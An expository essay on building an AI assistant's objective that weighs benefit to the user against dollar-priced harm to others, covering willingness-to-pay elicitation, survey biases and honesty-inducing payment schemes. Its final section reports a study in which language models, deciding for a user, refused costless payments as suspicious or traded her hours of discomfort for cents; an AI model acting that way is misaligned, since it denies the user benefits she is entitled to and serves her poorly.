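# Putting user benefit and social cost on a common scale in an AI assistant's objective

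## An objective that subtracts harm to others from benefit to the user

An AI assistant carries out tasks for a user, such as planning a journey, booking a hotel or ordering supplies. Many of these tasks also affect other people. A shortcut through a residential street gets the user home sooner, but residents hear more noise and other drivers on the street queue for longer. *The ethics of advanced AI assistants* (Gabriel and Manzini, 2024) describes thousands of assistants trying to book the same service for their users at once, which may crash the booking system.

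Economists call a harm that falls on people outside a transaction an externality. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the term to software agents that place orders for a firm. Such an order affects the vendor, the vendor's rivals and the manufacturer, and an order for a safety-critical part also affects the risk to workers. None of these people or firms had a say in giving the agent its authority. An agent that misreads a web page can do more harm than a clerk who does the same and places one bad order, because the agent can keep placing bad orders until someone corrects the page or stops it.

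An assistant built only to serve its user would ignore harm to others, but avoiding all such harm would make it hard to help with even planning a car journey. A designer who wants something in between has to decide how much benefit to the user justifies a given amount of harm to others. Comparing the two requires a common unit, and money is the one usually proposed.

### The objective and its terms

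Suppose the assistant can choose among several actions, including doing nothing. For each action, let *B* be the value to the user and *S* the harm to everyone else, both in dollars. The assistant picks the action with the largest *B* − *S*.

*S* is the external cost: the harm an action does to people other than the user, expressed in money. *B* is the user's willingness to pay (WTP), the most money she would give up to get the option. Its counterpart is willingness to accept (WTA), the least money a person would take to give up an option or put up with a nuisance. Designing Buildings' *Willingness to Accept* quotes the British Treasury's version, which infers a good's value from what survey respondents would take to part with it. WTP suits a user who stands to gain something, and WTA suits the residents who have to live with the noise. The two amounts can differ for the same person and the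 same thing, if only because her means limit what she can pay but not what she can ask.

The assistant's choice depends only on the differences between actions, so adding $100 to the *B* of every action doesn't change it. Converting both *B* and *S* into euros doesn't change it either. But if the assistant doubles every estimate of its user's benefit and leaves *S* as it was, it will choose exactly as if it had halved the weight on harm to others. An error in the scale of *B* therefore has the same effect as an error in that weight.

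Economists already model AI agents this way. *Delegation Rights* (2026) studies agents that operate a person's online accounts. The paper defines net value as the surplus that the user, the agent and the platform produce together, minus the cost to the platform and third parties from privacy leaks, fraud, system load and security holes. That cost falls as investment in the agent rises. The main difference from the objective discussed here is that the paper's positive term covers the joint gain of all three parties rather than the user's gain alone.

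### Why the harm often has a price and the benefit does not

Governments price external costs to decide which transport projects to fund. In Britain, the Department for Transport's *TAG Unit A5.4 Marginal External Costs* (2025) separates the costs a driver bears, such as fuel and her own travel time, from those she imposes on others, and gives the external costs in pence per kilometre. In its worked example for London in 2030, one more kilometre by car costs other people 72 pence in congestion, 3.7 pence in accidents, 2.6 pence in greenhouse gases, 0.7 pence in local air pollution and 0.3 pence in noise, all in 2010 prices. An assistant planning a drive across London could multiply these figures by the length of the trip to get a usable *S*.

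Congestion makes up about nine tenths of the total. To calculate it, the Department's traffic model estimates how much one additional car slows the others, multiplies the delay by a standard value of time, sums the result over everyone on the road and adds the change in their running costs. The external cost therefore includes an estimate of what time is worth to other people. A standard value is tolerable in this case because the delay falls on a great many drivers, and differences in how much of a hurry they are in roughly cancel out.

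*B* concerns one person on one morning. No agency publishes what twelve minutes are worth to her today, and a national average could be far off. Public appraisal seldom has this problem because its benefits are also totals. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the British government's manual for judging proposals, counts benefits, costs and risks across the whole population the government serves.

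Official prices for harm sometimes change for reasons other than new evidence. The US Department of Transportation's *Preparing a Benefit-Cost Analysis for the BUILD Discretionary Grant Program* (2026) points applicants to per-mile values for congestion, noise, safety and emissions. In May 2025, however, the Department removed its dollar values for carbon dioxide, and, citing an executive order, it no longer recommends that applicants price greenhouse gases. An assistant that took its prices from that guidance alone would now price carbon at zero. In Britain, the Department for Transport's *Forthcoming change* reports a delay to new congestion tables that the Department had hoped to release in May 2026. A designer would have to decide whose prices to use and how often to update them. From here on, we assume that the assistant has a reliable dollar amount for *S* and is uncertain only about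 *B*.

### Two routes across town

A user wants to drive across town, and the assistant has found two routes that cost her the same in fuel and are equally pleasant to drive. The fast route saves her 12 minutes but costs other people $3 more than the slow one.

Take the slow route as the baseline. If the user's time is worth *v* dollars an hour to her, then 12 minutes, a fifth of an hour, are worth 0.2*v*. The net gain from the fast route is

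0.2*v* − 3,

which is zero when *v* is 15. The break-even value is the value to the user at which an option's benefit exactly equals its external cost. Here it is $3 for the trip, or $15 an hour.

| Value of the user's time | *B* (12 minutes saved) | *B* − *S* | Route chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 an hour | $2 | −$1 | slow |
| $15 an hour | $3 | $0 | either |
| $20 an hour | $4 | $1 | fast |
| $40 an hour | $8 | $5 | fast |

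With the minutes and the $3 fixed, the choice depends only on the estimate of *v*, which has to fall on the same side of $15 an hour as the true value but need not be exact. If the user's time is worth $40 an hour, an estimate of $25 is far off but still leads to the right choice, whereas if it is worth $16, an estimate of $14 wrongly sends her the slow way.

If the city charged a $3 toll for the fast route, nobody would need to estimate each user's *v*, because users who valued the 12 minutes at more than $3 would pay and the rest would take the slow road. Economists call such a charge, set equal to the external cost, a Pigouvian tax. *Rethinking Optimization* (2025) lists it with cost-benefit analysis among the ways to internalise an externality, or make the decision-maker take it into account. Without a toll, the assistant has to predict whether its user would have paid one.

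### Between direct and social alignment

Researchers call an AI system aligned when it pursues the goals people want it to pursue. In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) distinguish two kinds of alignment by whose goals those are. A system has direct alignment when its goals are consistent with its operator's, regardless of how it affects others. It has social alignment when its goals are consistent with society's, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects.

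In one of their examples, Mark builds a recommendation model to maximise engagement on a social network. The model works, but political polarisation rises sharply, and Mark carries on. His system is directly aligned but socially misaligned. In a second version, Mark is dismayed by the polarisation, and the same system is a failure of direct alignment because he gave it a goal that left out something he cared about. Direct alignment therefore accounts for harm to others only to the extent that the operator cares about it.

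Korinek and Balwit use "operator" to mean whoever creates, runs and controls the system, and they allow that these may be different parties. With a consumer assistant, these roles are split between the company that builds it and the person who uses it. If the user's goals are the ones that count, an assistant that maximises *B* alone is directly aligned, and subtracting *S* moves it towards social alignment. On Korinek and Balwit's account, social alignment means giving external effects their proper weight, which in general does not require reducing them to zero. For example, a driver in enough of a hurry may still impose the $3 cost on others.

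The objective still falls well short of social alignment. Adding up dollars across people amounts to using a social welfare function (a formula that scores outcomes for society as a whole) in which each person's utility is proportional to their consumption. Korinek and Balwit point out that maximising such a function maximises total consumption and ignores who gets it, so a $3 loss counts the same for a banker as for a cleaner. They also warn that welfare functions, as economists commonly use them, may miss moral duties that society thinks important. Under *B* − *S*, a large enough benefit to the user can outweigh a violation of someone else's rights.

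Members of a society agree on some comparisons and disagree on others, so social preferences rank only some of the available choices. A socially aligned system has to respect that partial ranking, but *B* − *S* ranks every pair of actions, including those on which people are deeply divided. People can also disagree about what belongs in *S*, and treating *S* as given assumes that somebody has already settled this. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* includes a change in a rival's revenue among the effects of an agent's order. Korinek and Balwit observe that national and international norms permit firms to take business from each other. They class a company's AI system as socially aligned even where it imposes large losses on competitors, provided that it keeps to the law and the competition benefits consumers.

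### Ratings of harm converted into dollars

Some harms have no official price, so a designer has to construct one. *Audited Auctions* (Parker, Maayan and colleagues, 2026) does this for online advertising. Platforms sell their users' attention by auction, and the highest bidder can win regardless of how the advertisement affects the people who see it. Suppose that one bidder values the slot at 1 and would do others 1 unit of good, and a second values it at 2 and would do others 3 units of harm. An ordinary auction picks the second bidder and leaves society 1 unit worse off (2 − 3), when picking the first would have left it 2 units better off (1 + 1).

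*Audited Auctions* proposes a remedy, which is to audit advertisers and penalise harm. It defines a winner's contribution to welfare as its value *v* plus its externality *e*, which is negative for a harm, so *v* + *e* has the same form as *B* − *S*. Suppose honest bidding is the best strategy in the auction, and each winner expects a penalty equal to the harm it does (or a reward equal to the good). The paper proves that bidders then lower their bids by the amount of the harm, and the slots go to those with the largest net contributions.

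Simulating such auctions requires expressing harms in dollars. The paper does this using nearly 12,000 posts on X that carried Community Notes, which are user comments on whether a post is misleading. Notes that call a post misleading lower its score and notes that defend it raise the score, with more weight given to notes that more readers rated helpful. The paper divides the score by the post's age in months and multiplies it by a scaling parameter, ζ (zeta), in dollars per rating point. Against this amount, it counts $1 for every like, reply, repost or click.

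ζ decides a great deal. Imagine a post that draws 200 such actions a month and 100 net points against it. At a ζ of $1 the harm is $100 and the post is worth having. At $2.80 the harm is $280 and it is not. The break-even ζ is $2.

Parker and colleagues took two published estimates of what advertising costs the people exposed to it, $1.53 per thousand views of spam and $0.54 per interaction with a targeted advertisement. They divided these by the average score per view and per interaction in their own data, which gave $2.71 and $2.54 per point, and chose a baseline of about $2.50. The two results may be less close than they look, because the average score per view in the paper's summary statistics implies roughly $3.20 rather than $2.71. They then ran the simulation at six values from $1 to $10, with $2.80 as the representative case. They suggest interpreting the $10 value as the harm to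 viewers plus about twice that much harm to the rest of society.

In one setting, ranking bidders by *v* + *e* improved on the ordinary auction by $52 per winning advertisement per month at a ζ of $2.80, and by $621 at $10. The gain therefore rose about twelvefold while ζ rose less than fourfold. The paper describes ζ as inherently difficult to estimate and its dollar totals as illustrative. Community Notes mostly flag misinformation, and many of the posts were probably never advertisements. The exercise is good evidence that a designer can convert ratings into dollars by a documented method that others can dispute, but it gives little support for any particular rate.

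Parker and colleagues count whatever concern for others a bidder already has as part of *v*, and put into *e* only what the bidder leaves out. An assistant's user who hates to disturb the neighbours would likewise offer less for the short cut, so subtracting the full external cost from that offer would count the harm to the neighbours twice. In a real auction, advertisers reveal *v* by bidding their own money, whereas the user of an assistant places no bid.

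### The case for a price

An assistant that sometimes harms others to benefit its user is trading one against the other at some rate, even if nobody has written that rate down. Suppose that today it takes the fast route, which saves the user 12 minutes and costs others $3. Tomorrow it declines a detour that would save her 30 minutes and cost others $5. The first choice is right only if her time is worth more than $15 an hour, and the second only if it is worth less than $10. Unless her circumstances have changed, one of the two choices is wrong. Someone could plausibly defend either choice on its own, and the inconsistency only becomes visible when both are expressed in dollars.

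Using figures also lets outsiders check the work. The US Department of Transportation asks applicants for an unlocked spreadsheet and a record of their assumptions. Its economists correct errors and test how far the result depends on the key inputs, which the Department says "adds a degree of rigor". An assistant could similarly log *B*, *S* and the break-even value for each decision, and a critic who thought $3 too low could put in $6 and see which choices changed. The Department's reviewers also consider benefits that nobody has been able to price, whereas a formula alone counts anything without a price as zero.

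Even with a complete and correct *S*, three difficulties remain. First, the assistant has to estimate what an option is worth to a user who has probably never put a figure on it. Second, a rich user will tend to pay more than a poor one for the same 12 minutes, so the objective will let her impose more harm on other people. Third, although $4 of benefit to the user is more money than $3 of cost to strangers, her gain in well-being may not be larger than their loss, and it may not be possible to compare the two at all.

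## Estimating willingness to pay from what the user says

The simplest way to learn what 12 minutes are worth to a user is to ask her. Market researchers ask such questions about products that don't exist yet, and economists ask them about things that aren't sold, such as clean air. The answer is a stated preference, meaning one that a person reports when asked rather than reveals through a choice with real consequences. *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) divides the methods into direct ones, which ask about an amount of money, and indirect ones, which infer the amount from choices between products.

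### Asking about an amount

The assistant can ask an open question, such as "What is the most you would pay to arrive 12 minutes sooner?" If the user says $4, the assistant sets *B* to $4. This takes one question and no statistics, but most people have never thought about the matter and find the question hard to answer. It also makes them think more about price than they would in a shop. Because the assistant subtracts harm to others separately, it should ask the user what the time is worth to her, leaving aside any harm to the neighbours.

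In a closed question, the assistant names a price and the user answers yes or no. This is easier to answer than an open question but gives only a bound on her willingness to pay. When the external cost is known, a bound may be all the assistant needs. In the running example, it only has to ask whether she would pay the break-even price of $3.

The assistant can narrow down the amount by asking several closed questions in a row. Suppose it initially believes that the 12 minutes are worth between $0 and $16. The user says no to $8, yes to $4, no to $6 and no to $5, so the value lies between $4 and $5. Market researchers use a similar procedure called choice bracketing, in which each price depends on the previous answer and a respondent who turns down the last price gets an open question.

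### Inferring an amount from choices

Conjoint analysis estimates willingness to pay without asking respondents to name an amount. Marketing researchers have used it since the 1970s, according to *Your Reviews Replicate You* (2026). In its choice-based form, respondents repeatedly pick one of several products that differ in a few attributes, including price. For routes, each option might list the minutes saved, whether the road is scenic, and a toll. The two routes in the running example cost the user the same, so the assistant has to invent the toll.

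A discrete choice model is a statistical model that recovers the weight of each attribute, price included, from choices between options. The most common one, the logit model, gives each option *j* a score

*V*ⱼ = β_time · (minutes saved) + β_scenic · (1 if scenic, 0 if not) + β_price · (toll in dollars).

The model adds a random term to each score to stand for everything else that might sway the user. With the random terms drawn independently from one particular distribution (the Gumbel), the probability that she picks option *j* is

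*P*(*j*) = exp(*V*ⱼ) / Σₖ exp(*V*ₖ),

where the sum runs over all the options on offer. Fitting the model means finding the weights that make her actual choices most probable. The weight on price comes out negative, since people prefer to pay less.

WTP follows from asking how much the toll could rise, in return for one more minute saved, before the option became less attractive than it was. Call that rise *w*. The score stays the same when β_time + β_price · *w* = 0, so

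*w* = −β_time / β_price.

The same formula works for any other attribute: divide its weight by the weight on price and reverse the sign.

Suppose a user's choices give weights of 0.12 per minute saved, 0.60 for a scenic route and −0.40 per dollar. A minute is then worth 0.12/0.40 = $0.30 to her, or $18 an hour, and a scenic route is worth $1.50. If the fast route saves her 12 minutes, worth $3.60, and costs others $3, she should get it. If she had to pay that $3 as a toll, the model predicts that she would choose the fast route only about 56% of the time, because it would score 0.12 × 12 − 0.40 × 3 = 0.24 and a free slow route would score zero.

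Doubling all three weights raises the chance that she pays the $3 toll to about 62%, because larger weights reduce the influence of the random term, but a minute is still worth 0.24/0.80 = $0.30. In general, multiplying every weight by the same factor λ gives −λβ_time/(λβ_price), and λ cancels. Because the scale of the weights reflects how consistently a person chooses and doesn't affect her WTP, WTP can be compared between a user who answers carefully and one who answers carelessly, though the careless user has to answer more questions before the estimate settles.

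Dividing by the price weight is also the method's weak point. If the true price weight is −0.40 but the estimate is −0.20, the same user appears to value her time at $36 an hour. A person who ignored the tolls would have a price weight near zero and an absurdly large WTP.

An assistant will rarely see one user make dozens of choices. *What is in a Price?* (2025) estimates willingness to pay with Bayesian hierarchical models, which treat each person's weights as a draw from a distribution across the population. The estimate for someone who has made two choices is close to the population average, and it moves towards her own answers as she makes more.

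Researchers can also estimate WTP from a language model's choices. Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, fitted logit models to choices that language models made on behalf of travellers, to find the WTP those choices imply when none is specified.

### Choosing the next question

Adaptive conjoint analysis shortens the questionnaire by using earlier answers to choose later questions. An assistant can do the same in conversation. It starts with a prior, which gives a probability for each value the user might have. It then asks the question whose answer should be most informative, and uses the answer to update the probabilities by Bayes' rule.

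Suppose the assistant thinks the user's time is worth $10, $20 or $40 an hour, with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. The 12 minutes are then worth $2, $4 or $8 to her. The assistant asks whether she would pay $3 for them. People sometimes answer against their own interest, so we use a logit model with a price weight of −1 to calculate the probability that she says yes.

| Value of time | Before asking | Chance of a yes at $3 | After a yes | After a no |
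|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 an hour | 50% | 27% | 24% | 82% |
| $20 an hour | 30% | 73% | 40% | 18% |
| $40 an hour | 20% | 99% | 36% | under 1% |

Before the assistant asks its question, the expected value of the 12 minutes is $3.80. A yes raises it to $4.95, and a no lowers it to $2.38, which changes the route.

The standard measure of a question's worth is its expected information gain, which is how much the answer reduces uncertainty on average, measured in bits. The $3 question yields 0.31 bits. A $6 question would yield 0.43, because a user who values the trip at $8 differs enough from the other two that her answer would identify her fairly reliably. But the assistant doesn't need to tell a $20 user from a $40 user, since both should get the fast route. In this example, the $3 question leads to better route choices on average, even though it reveals less about the user. A system that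 only maximises information gain can therefore ask the wrong question, and it must separately consider whether any question is worth the interruption.

Several recent systems run this loop with a language model. *GUIDE* (2026) keeps many candidate weightings of what the user cares about, each with a probability. It ranks possible questions by expected information gain and can look ahead for a first question that allows a more informative follow-up. When a user says which of two things matters more to her, *GUIDE* shifts the ratio of their weights. It also converts free-text remarks, such as "I can't be late today", into vectors whose length sets the strength of the evidence, and it caps how far one remark can move the estimate. A separate layer records rules and conditions that no set of weights can express. For example, a user who means "Never take the motorway with the children in the car"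 has no WTP for the motorway.

*BED-LLM* (2025), named after Bayesian experimental design, compared ways of choosing questions to learn a user's taste in films. A language model played users with 200 taste profiles written by the experimenters and answered the questions. The questioner then recommended films, and another model rated how well they fit the profile. Choosing questions by expected information gain led to better-rated films than simply prompting a model to ask questions. It also did better than an entropy baseline, which favours questions whose answers are hard to predict, even when those answers would be mostly noise.

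*Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies* (Huang, Lock and colleagues, 2025) applies language models to auctions in which people bid on bundles of goods. Stating a value for every possible bundle is exhausting, so the paper uses a language model as an intermediary between bidder and auctioneer, and bidders answer its ordinary-language questions about what they want. In a purpose-built test environment, the best design reached a nearly efficient allocation with a fifth as many queries as a classical method.

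Many elicitation systems don't need to measure preferences in money. *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025) surveys earlier work, including GATE, in which a model asks users free-form questions to find out what they want it to do, and PEBOL, which uses methods from Bayesian optimisation to choose what to ask about next. In *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026), the baseline questioner is told to ask one easy question per turn and then score each preference from 1 to 5. A user who gives speed a 5 and quiet roads a 2 has told the assistant how to rank routes for her, but not how many dollars a minute is worth to her. To learn that, the assistant has to include a price in at least some of its questions.

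The results for *BED-LLM* come from simulated users, and *Your Reviews Replicate You* goes further by replacing the respondents to a conjoint survey with "digital twins" built from customers' reviews. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of substitution in *PRISM-X*. They had 530 people from 52 countries talk to four language models and rank them, then had GPT-4o play each participant in the same experiment. In aggregate, the simulated rankings had a correlation of 0.99 with the human ones, but the match for individuals was poor. Even when GPT-4o could read a person's conversations, it identified their favourite model only 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The participants' own ratings agreed with their first choice 69% of the time.

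*B* concerns one user, and the simulation was weak for individuals. A model newer than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, might do better. Participants also preferred being asked. On a scale of acceptability from 0 to 100, they rated methods that rely on their explicit judgements at 74 on average, and methods that infer their preferences from things like chat history or demographics at 53.

### Saying and paying

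People tend to say they would pay more than they do pay when the money is real, a gap called hypothetical bias. Schmidt and Bijmolt pooled 77 studies that measured both amounts for the same product and found that stated amounts were 21% higher on average. Other meta-analyses report far larger gaps. Kanya et al. (2019) put the ratio of stated to actual values at 1.79, and *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, with 462 observations from 87 studies, puts it at about two.

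If a user says that saving 12 minutes is worth $4, the route depends on which correction is used. Dividing by 1.21 gives $3.31, which is enough to justify the fast road, but dividing by 1.79 gives $2.23, which favors the slow one.

Schmidt and Bijmolt's figure is probably the better guide here, because they looked only at private goods, and only the user benefits from arriving sooner. Kanya et al. also warn that the hypothetical and real surveys in their sample often differed in other aspects of their design, which may account for some of the ratio. Even among consumer goods, though, the bias varies a good deal. Schmidt and Bijmolt's model predicts that direct questions overstate WTP by 9% for everyday purchases and by 28% for specialty goods, which people make a special effort to find. In 16 of their 115 comparisons, people paid more than they had said they would. A correction that is right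 on average can therefore be wrong for a particular user.

It is also unclear whether conjoint analysis reduces the bias. Pricing textbooks recommend it over direct questions because choosing between products resembles shopping. But Schmidt and Bijmolt found that indirect methods overstate WTP by about 10 percentage points more than direct questions do. One explanation they offer is coherent arbitrariness, in which people make their first choice more or less at random and then stay consistent with it, so their answers fit a model well without reflecting what they would pay. In contrast, Penn and Hu (2018), in *Understanding hypothetical bias*, found across 131 studies that choice experiments were associated with less bias. An assistant's designer could reasonably pick either method and should check the estimates against real purchases where there are any.

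One remedy researchers have tried is "cheap talk", a short warning, read out before the question, that respondents tend to overstate. An assistant could deliver it in a sentence. In a meta-analysis of 67 studies, *Cheap talk efficacy under potential and actual Hypothetical Bias*, Penn and Hu (2019) found that it lowers stated values by about 20% on average. That would roughly cancel a 21% overstatement, but would leave someone who doubles her true value still 60% too high. The warning does work better where the bias is larger.

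With a certainty follow-up, researchers ask respondents how sure they are and count a hesitant yes as a no. A strict enough cut-off can remove the bias or even push the estimate too low. "Consequentiality" means persuading respondents that their answers will affect what happens. In their 2018 analysis, Penn and Hu found that both methods reduce the bias, as cheap talk does, but that using an auction format instead of a conventional question made little difference. Users who can watch an assistant change the route should readily believe that their answers matter, but this may also give them a reason to exaggerate, as the last part of this section explains.

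### Buying prices, selling prices and other distortions

The way an assistant frames its question can change the amount a user states. If it offers the fast route as an improvement and asks what the user would pay for it, it measures willingness to pay (WTP). If it treats the fast route as already hers and asks what discount would persuade her to give it up, it measures willingness to accept (WTA), which is usually higher. Tuncel and Hammitt (2014), in *A new meta-analysis on the WTP/WTA disparity*, compared studies that measured both for the same good. On average, people wanted 3.28 times as much to give up a good as they would pay to get it, and 6.23 times as much for environmental goods. *Valuing healthcare goods and services* found a smaller ratio for health care, 1.86, using data on individual respondents from six papers.

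A ratio of 1.86 is enough to reverse the result in the running example. A user who would pay $2 for the 12 minutes might want $3.72 to give them up, and the $3 external cost lies between the two. Tuncel and Hammitt found that the gap is smaller for ordinary private goods, for people with practice in valuing the good, and for methods that reward honest answers, but concluded that hypothetical questions and poor survey design don't fully explain it. A designer therefore can't rely on better questions to remove the gap and has to decide which route counts as the starting point. We have taken the slow route as the baseline, which makes WTP the right measure for the user and treats the quiet of the residential street as something the residents already have.

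Respondents' answers may also vary too little with quantity. In a survey from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from dying in oil ponds, and the average answer was close to $80 in every group. A user might similarly offer $4 to save 12 minutes and $5 to save 24. The first answer implies $20 an hour and the second $12.50, which lie on opposite sides of the $15 break-even. Asking about more than one quantity exposes the inconsistency but doesn't show which answer to believe. A logit model with a single weight per minute will average the two and hide it. Some of the drop in the hourly rate may be real, if the first few minutes saved are the ones that get her to a meeting on time.

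Anchoring pulls a person's answer towards whatever number they have just seen. In a 2003 study of what they called coherent arbitrariness, Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked students whether they would buy various goods at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then asked for the most they would pay. Students with high digits named amounts 57% to 107% higher than those with low digits, depending on the good, even though the sale was real. An assistant that opens with "Would you pay $10?" may therefore raise all later answers. If it draws the opening price at random, the errors cancel out across many users. For a single user, it can work up from a low price on one occasion and down from a high price on another, and use the gap between the results as a measure of its uncertainty.

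Schmidt and Bijmolt found that the hypothetical bias was about 9 percentage points larger in studies where the same person gave both the stated and the real amount than in studies that asked different people. One might expect the reverse, because a person's first answer could anchor the second.

### Bids that reward honesty

The 1964 Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure (BDM) gives people a financial reason to state their true WTP. The buyer names the most she would pay, and the experimenter then draws a price at random. If the price is no higher than her bid, she must buy the item at that price. Otherwise, there is no sale.

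Her bid determines whether she buys but doesn't affect the price. Suppose an item is worth $5 to her. If she bids $7 and the price is $6, she pays $6 for something worth $5. If she bids $3 and the price is $4, she misses a chance to gain $1. Bidding above or below $5 can leave her worse off in these ways, but never better off than bidding $5. In a Vickrey auction, where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, bidding one's true value is the best strategy for the same reason.

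Kirk and colleagues used a version of BDM in *PRISM-X* to measure WTP for four AI assistants: an off-the-shelf Llama model, a version trained on ratings pooled from many people, a version trained to adapt to each participant's own past ratings, and a Llama model with a description of the participant in its prompt. After each of four conversations, participants used sliders to bid between $0 and $10 for a weekly subscription to each model. According to the instructions, the researchers would select one model at random and sell access to it at cost price to anyone who had bid at least that much. The cost price, which participants didn't know, replaced BDM's randomly drawn price. The researchers checked participants' understanding with questions about two worked examples, and showed anyone who got an answer wrong the correct one with an explanation.

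The average bid was $2.96 a week, the median was $2.50, and 18% of bids were zero. Relative to their bids for the off-the-shelf model, participants bid $0.43 more for the individually adapted model, $0.33 more for the model trained on pooled ratings, and $0.22 less for the prompted model. The $0.10 difference between the two trained models was borderline statistically significant. Measured by bids, most of the benefit came from training on pooled ratings, and adapting the model to the individual added little.

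Kirk and colleagues did not sell any subscriptions. They call the bids hypothetical, and at the debriefing they told participants that technical and ethical constraints ruled out delivery. The instructions described a real sale, so participants who believed them had a reason to bid honestly, while those who doubted them may have overstated what they would pay, as people do in any survey.

The differences between models look more trustworthy than the size of the bids. For each additional question about the price that participants answered correctly, they bid $0.50 less on average, so some of the $2.96 may reflect misunderstanding. Adjusting for comprehension did not change any of the three differences between models. This is somewhat reassuring for an assistant, because its choice depends only on differences between options.

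The bids also varied far more from person to person than the ratings did. Stable differences between participants accounted for about 62% of the variation in bids that the statistical model left unexplained, compared with 23% for ratings on a scale from 0 to 100. An average price would therefore be a poor estimate for most participants. Bids and ratings agreed on which model was best 72% of the time. Simple behavioural signals, such as which model a person wrote to first, agreed with the person's explicit judgements only 30% to 39% of the time, so watching what users do in a chat window is a doubtful substitute for asking them.

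### Users with a reason to exaggerate

So far we have assumed that users try to answer truthfully. But the user of an assistant that maximises *B* − *S* has a reason to overstate her willingness to pay, because a higher *B* gets her more of what she wants at other people's expense. A shopper who suspects that her answers will influence the retail price has a reason to understate it.

Suppose the 12 minutes are worth $1 to a user. If she says so, the assistant picks the slow route, but if she claims $20, it picks the fast one. The lie gains her $1 and costs other people $3, a net loss of $2. Because users don't pay that $3 themselves, anyone who prefers the fast route even slightly does best to claim it is worth at least $3.

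The corrections for hypothetical bias don't help, because they assume that people overstate by accident and by a typical amount. Dividing $20 by 1.21 still leaves over $16. Rejecting implausible claims doesn't help much either, because the user only has to claim more than the break-even value, and a claim of $5, or $25 an hour, looks ordinary.

Charging her the external cost removes the incentive to exaggerate. Suppose the assistant takes the fast route whenever she claims at least $3, and bills her $3 when it does. If she claims $20 now, she pays $3 for time that is worth $1 to her, so she does better to tell the truth. A user whose time is worth $8 gains $5 by telling the truth and has no reason to claim more or less. As in BDM, her claim determines whether she gets the fast route but doesn't affect the price.

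This is a simple case of a scheme that the economists Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves developed separately in the early 1970s. Each person pays for the loss that her report causes others by changing the decision. With any number of actions, the user pays the *S* of whichever action the assistant takes and is left with *B* − *S*, which the assistant is trying to maximise. Her interests then match the assistant's objective, so misreporting *B* could only lead it to an action that leaves her worse off. The money can go to the residents or the city, as long as none of it comes back to her in a way that depends on what she claimed. If the charge depended directly on her claim, for instance if she were billed the amount she named, she would have a reason to understate *B*.

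An assistant that only subtracts $3 in its own calculations uses the same formula but doesn't charge the user. If the assistant knows *B* from some other source, the notional price still keeps it from choosing the fast route when the benefit is too small. Unlike a real charge, though, a notional price gives the user no reason to tell the truth. She puts no money behind her claim, so the assistant has only her word and can't tell an urgent trip from an ordinary one that she describes as urgent.

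Market researchers have a partial substitute for charging every time. In incentive-aligned conjoint analysis, which Schmidt and Bijmolt describe, respondents make many choices, and the researcher then picks one at random and carries it out with real money. Any choice could be the one carried out, so respondents do best to answer honestly every time. An assistant could run such a session when a user signs up, but it would also use her answers to choose routes on every later journey. The user who values 12 minutes at $1 could say that she would pay $3. She would lose $2 if that choice were carried out, but she would then gain $1 on every trip for which the assistant gave her the fast route, so she would be ahead by the third such trip.

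A designer could instead give each user a monthly allowance of points and deduct the external cost of each trip from it. This would discourage exaggeration, since points spent on an ordinary morning would not be available on an urgent one. But a point has no fixed value in dollars. Someone who drives once a week would have points to spare and could take the fast route for almost no benefit, while a daily commuter with the same allowance would have to save hers for emergencies.

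## The values language models assign to a user's money, time and comfort

Most requests to an assistant don't include how much the user values different outcomes. A user who types "book me a hotel near the conference" hasn't said what a better room is worth to her, and an assistant that asked every time would be tiresome. When several hotels fit the request, the language model behind the assistant picks one. Its choices imply monetary values for her time, her comfort and the quality of what she gets, and an assistant that relied on the model for *B* would use those values.

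A designer therefore needs to know what the model assumes about a user by default, and how well it predicts what a particular person would pay when given information about her. A model could have accurate defaults but predict individuals poorly, for instance by giving everyone the population average.

### Money for waiting, walking, hunger and pain

In *Cash or Comfort?*, Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025) offered six language models money in return for a user's discomfort. They told each model that it was an assistant the user relied on to make all her decisions. In the waiting scenario, she has arrived for an appointment she has already paid for, and she can get part of the price back by waiting longer. She has nothing else to do that day, and the waiting room has snacks and a bathroom. In the other scenarios, she can walk to a different location, wait longer for a food delivery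 when there is nothing to eat at home, or take an electric shock set at a percentage of the most pain she will tolerate. The models could only answer yes or no.

The researchers varied the payment from €0.10 to €1,000 and fitted a logistic curve to the answers. They defined the price of an inconvenience, a willingness to accept (WTA), as the payment at which the model accepts half the time.

| Model | Waiting 60 minutes | Walking 5 km | Waiting 60 minutes for food | Shock at 50% of tolerance |
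|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | €0.20 | €2.57 | €2.15 | €1.86 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | €0.96 | €1.64 | €4.19 | €1.07 |
| DeepSeek V3 | €1.82 | €4.03 | €5.93 | €1.33 |
| GPT-4o | €5.32 | €22.25 | €23.18 | €148.74 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | €7.95 | €2.84 | under €0.10 | over €1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | €11.09 | €8.57 | €52.47 | €4.77 |

Claude's price for an hour of waiting was the highest of any model's, at 55 times Gemini's. But a model that set a high price on one discomfort didn't necessarily do so on another. Claude accepted the shock for less than €5. Mixtral turned down €1,000 for the shock but accepted an hour of hunger for the user in exchange for a few cents.

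The study has no human benchmark because it didn't put the same questions to people, but some of the answers would be odd from anyone. Llama and Gemini accepted waits of up to five hours for about €1, and Mixtral declined €1,000 for a walk of 10 km. Every model tended, in at least one scenario, to refuse money that came with no discomfort, such as €1,000 for waiting zero minutes. When asked why, the models often replied that the offer was suspicious. People distrust free money too, and some of that caution could be useful in an assistant that handles real payments. But a refusal based on suspicion doesn't measure what the user's time is worth. Some models also rejected round sums of €10, €100 or €1,000 while accepting amounts close to them, which is harder to justify.

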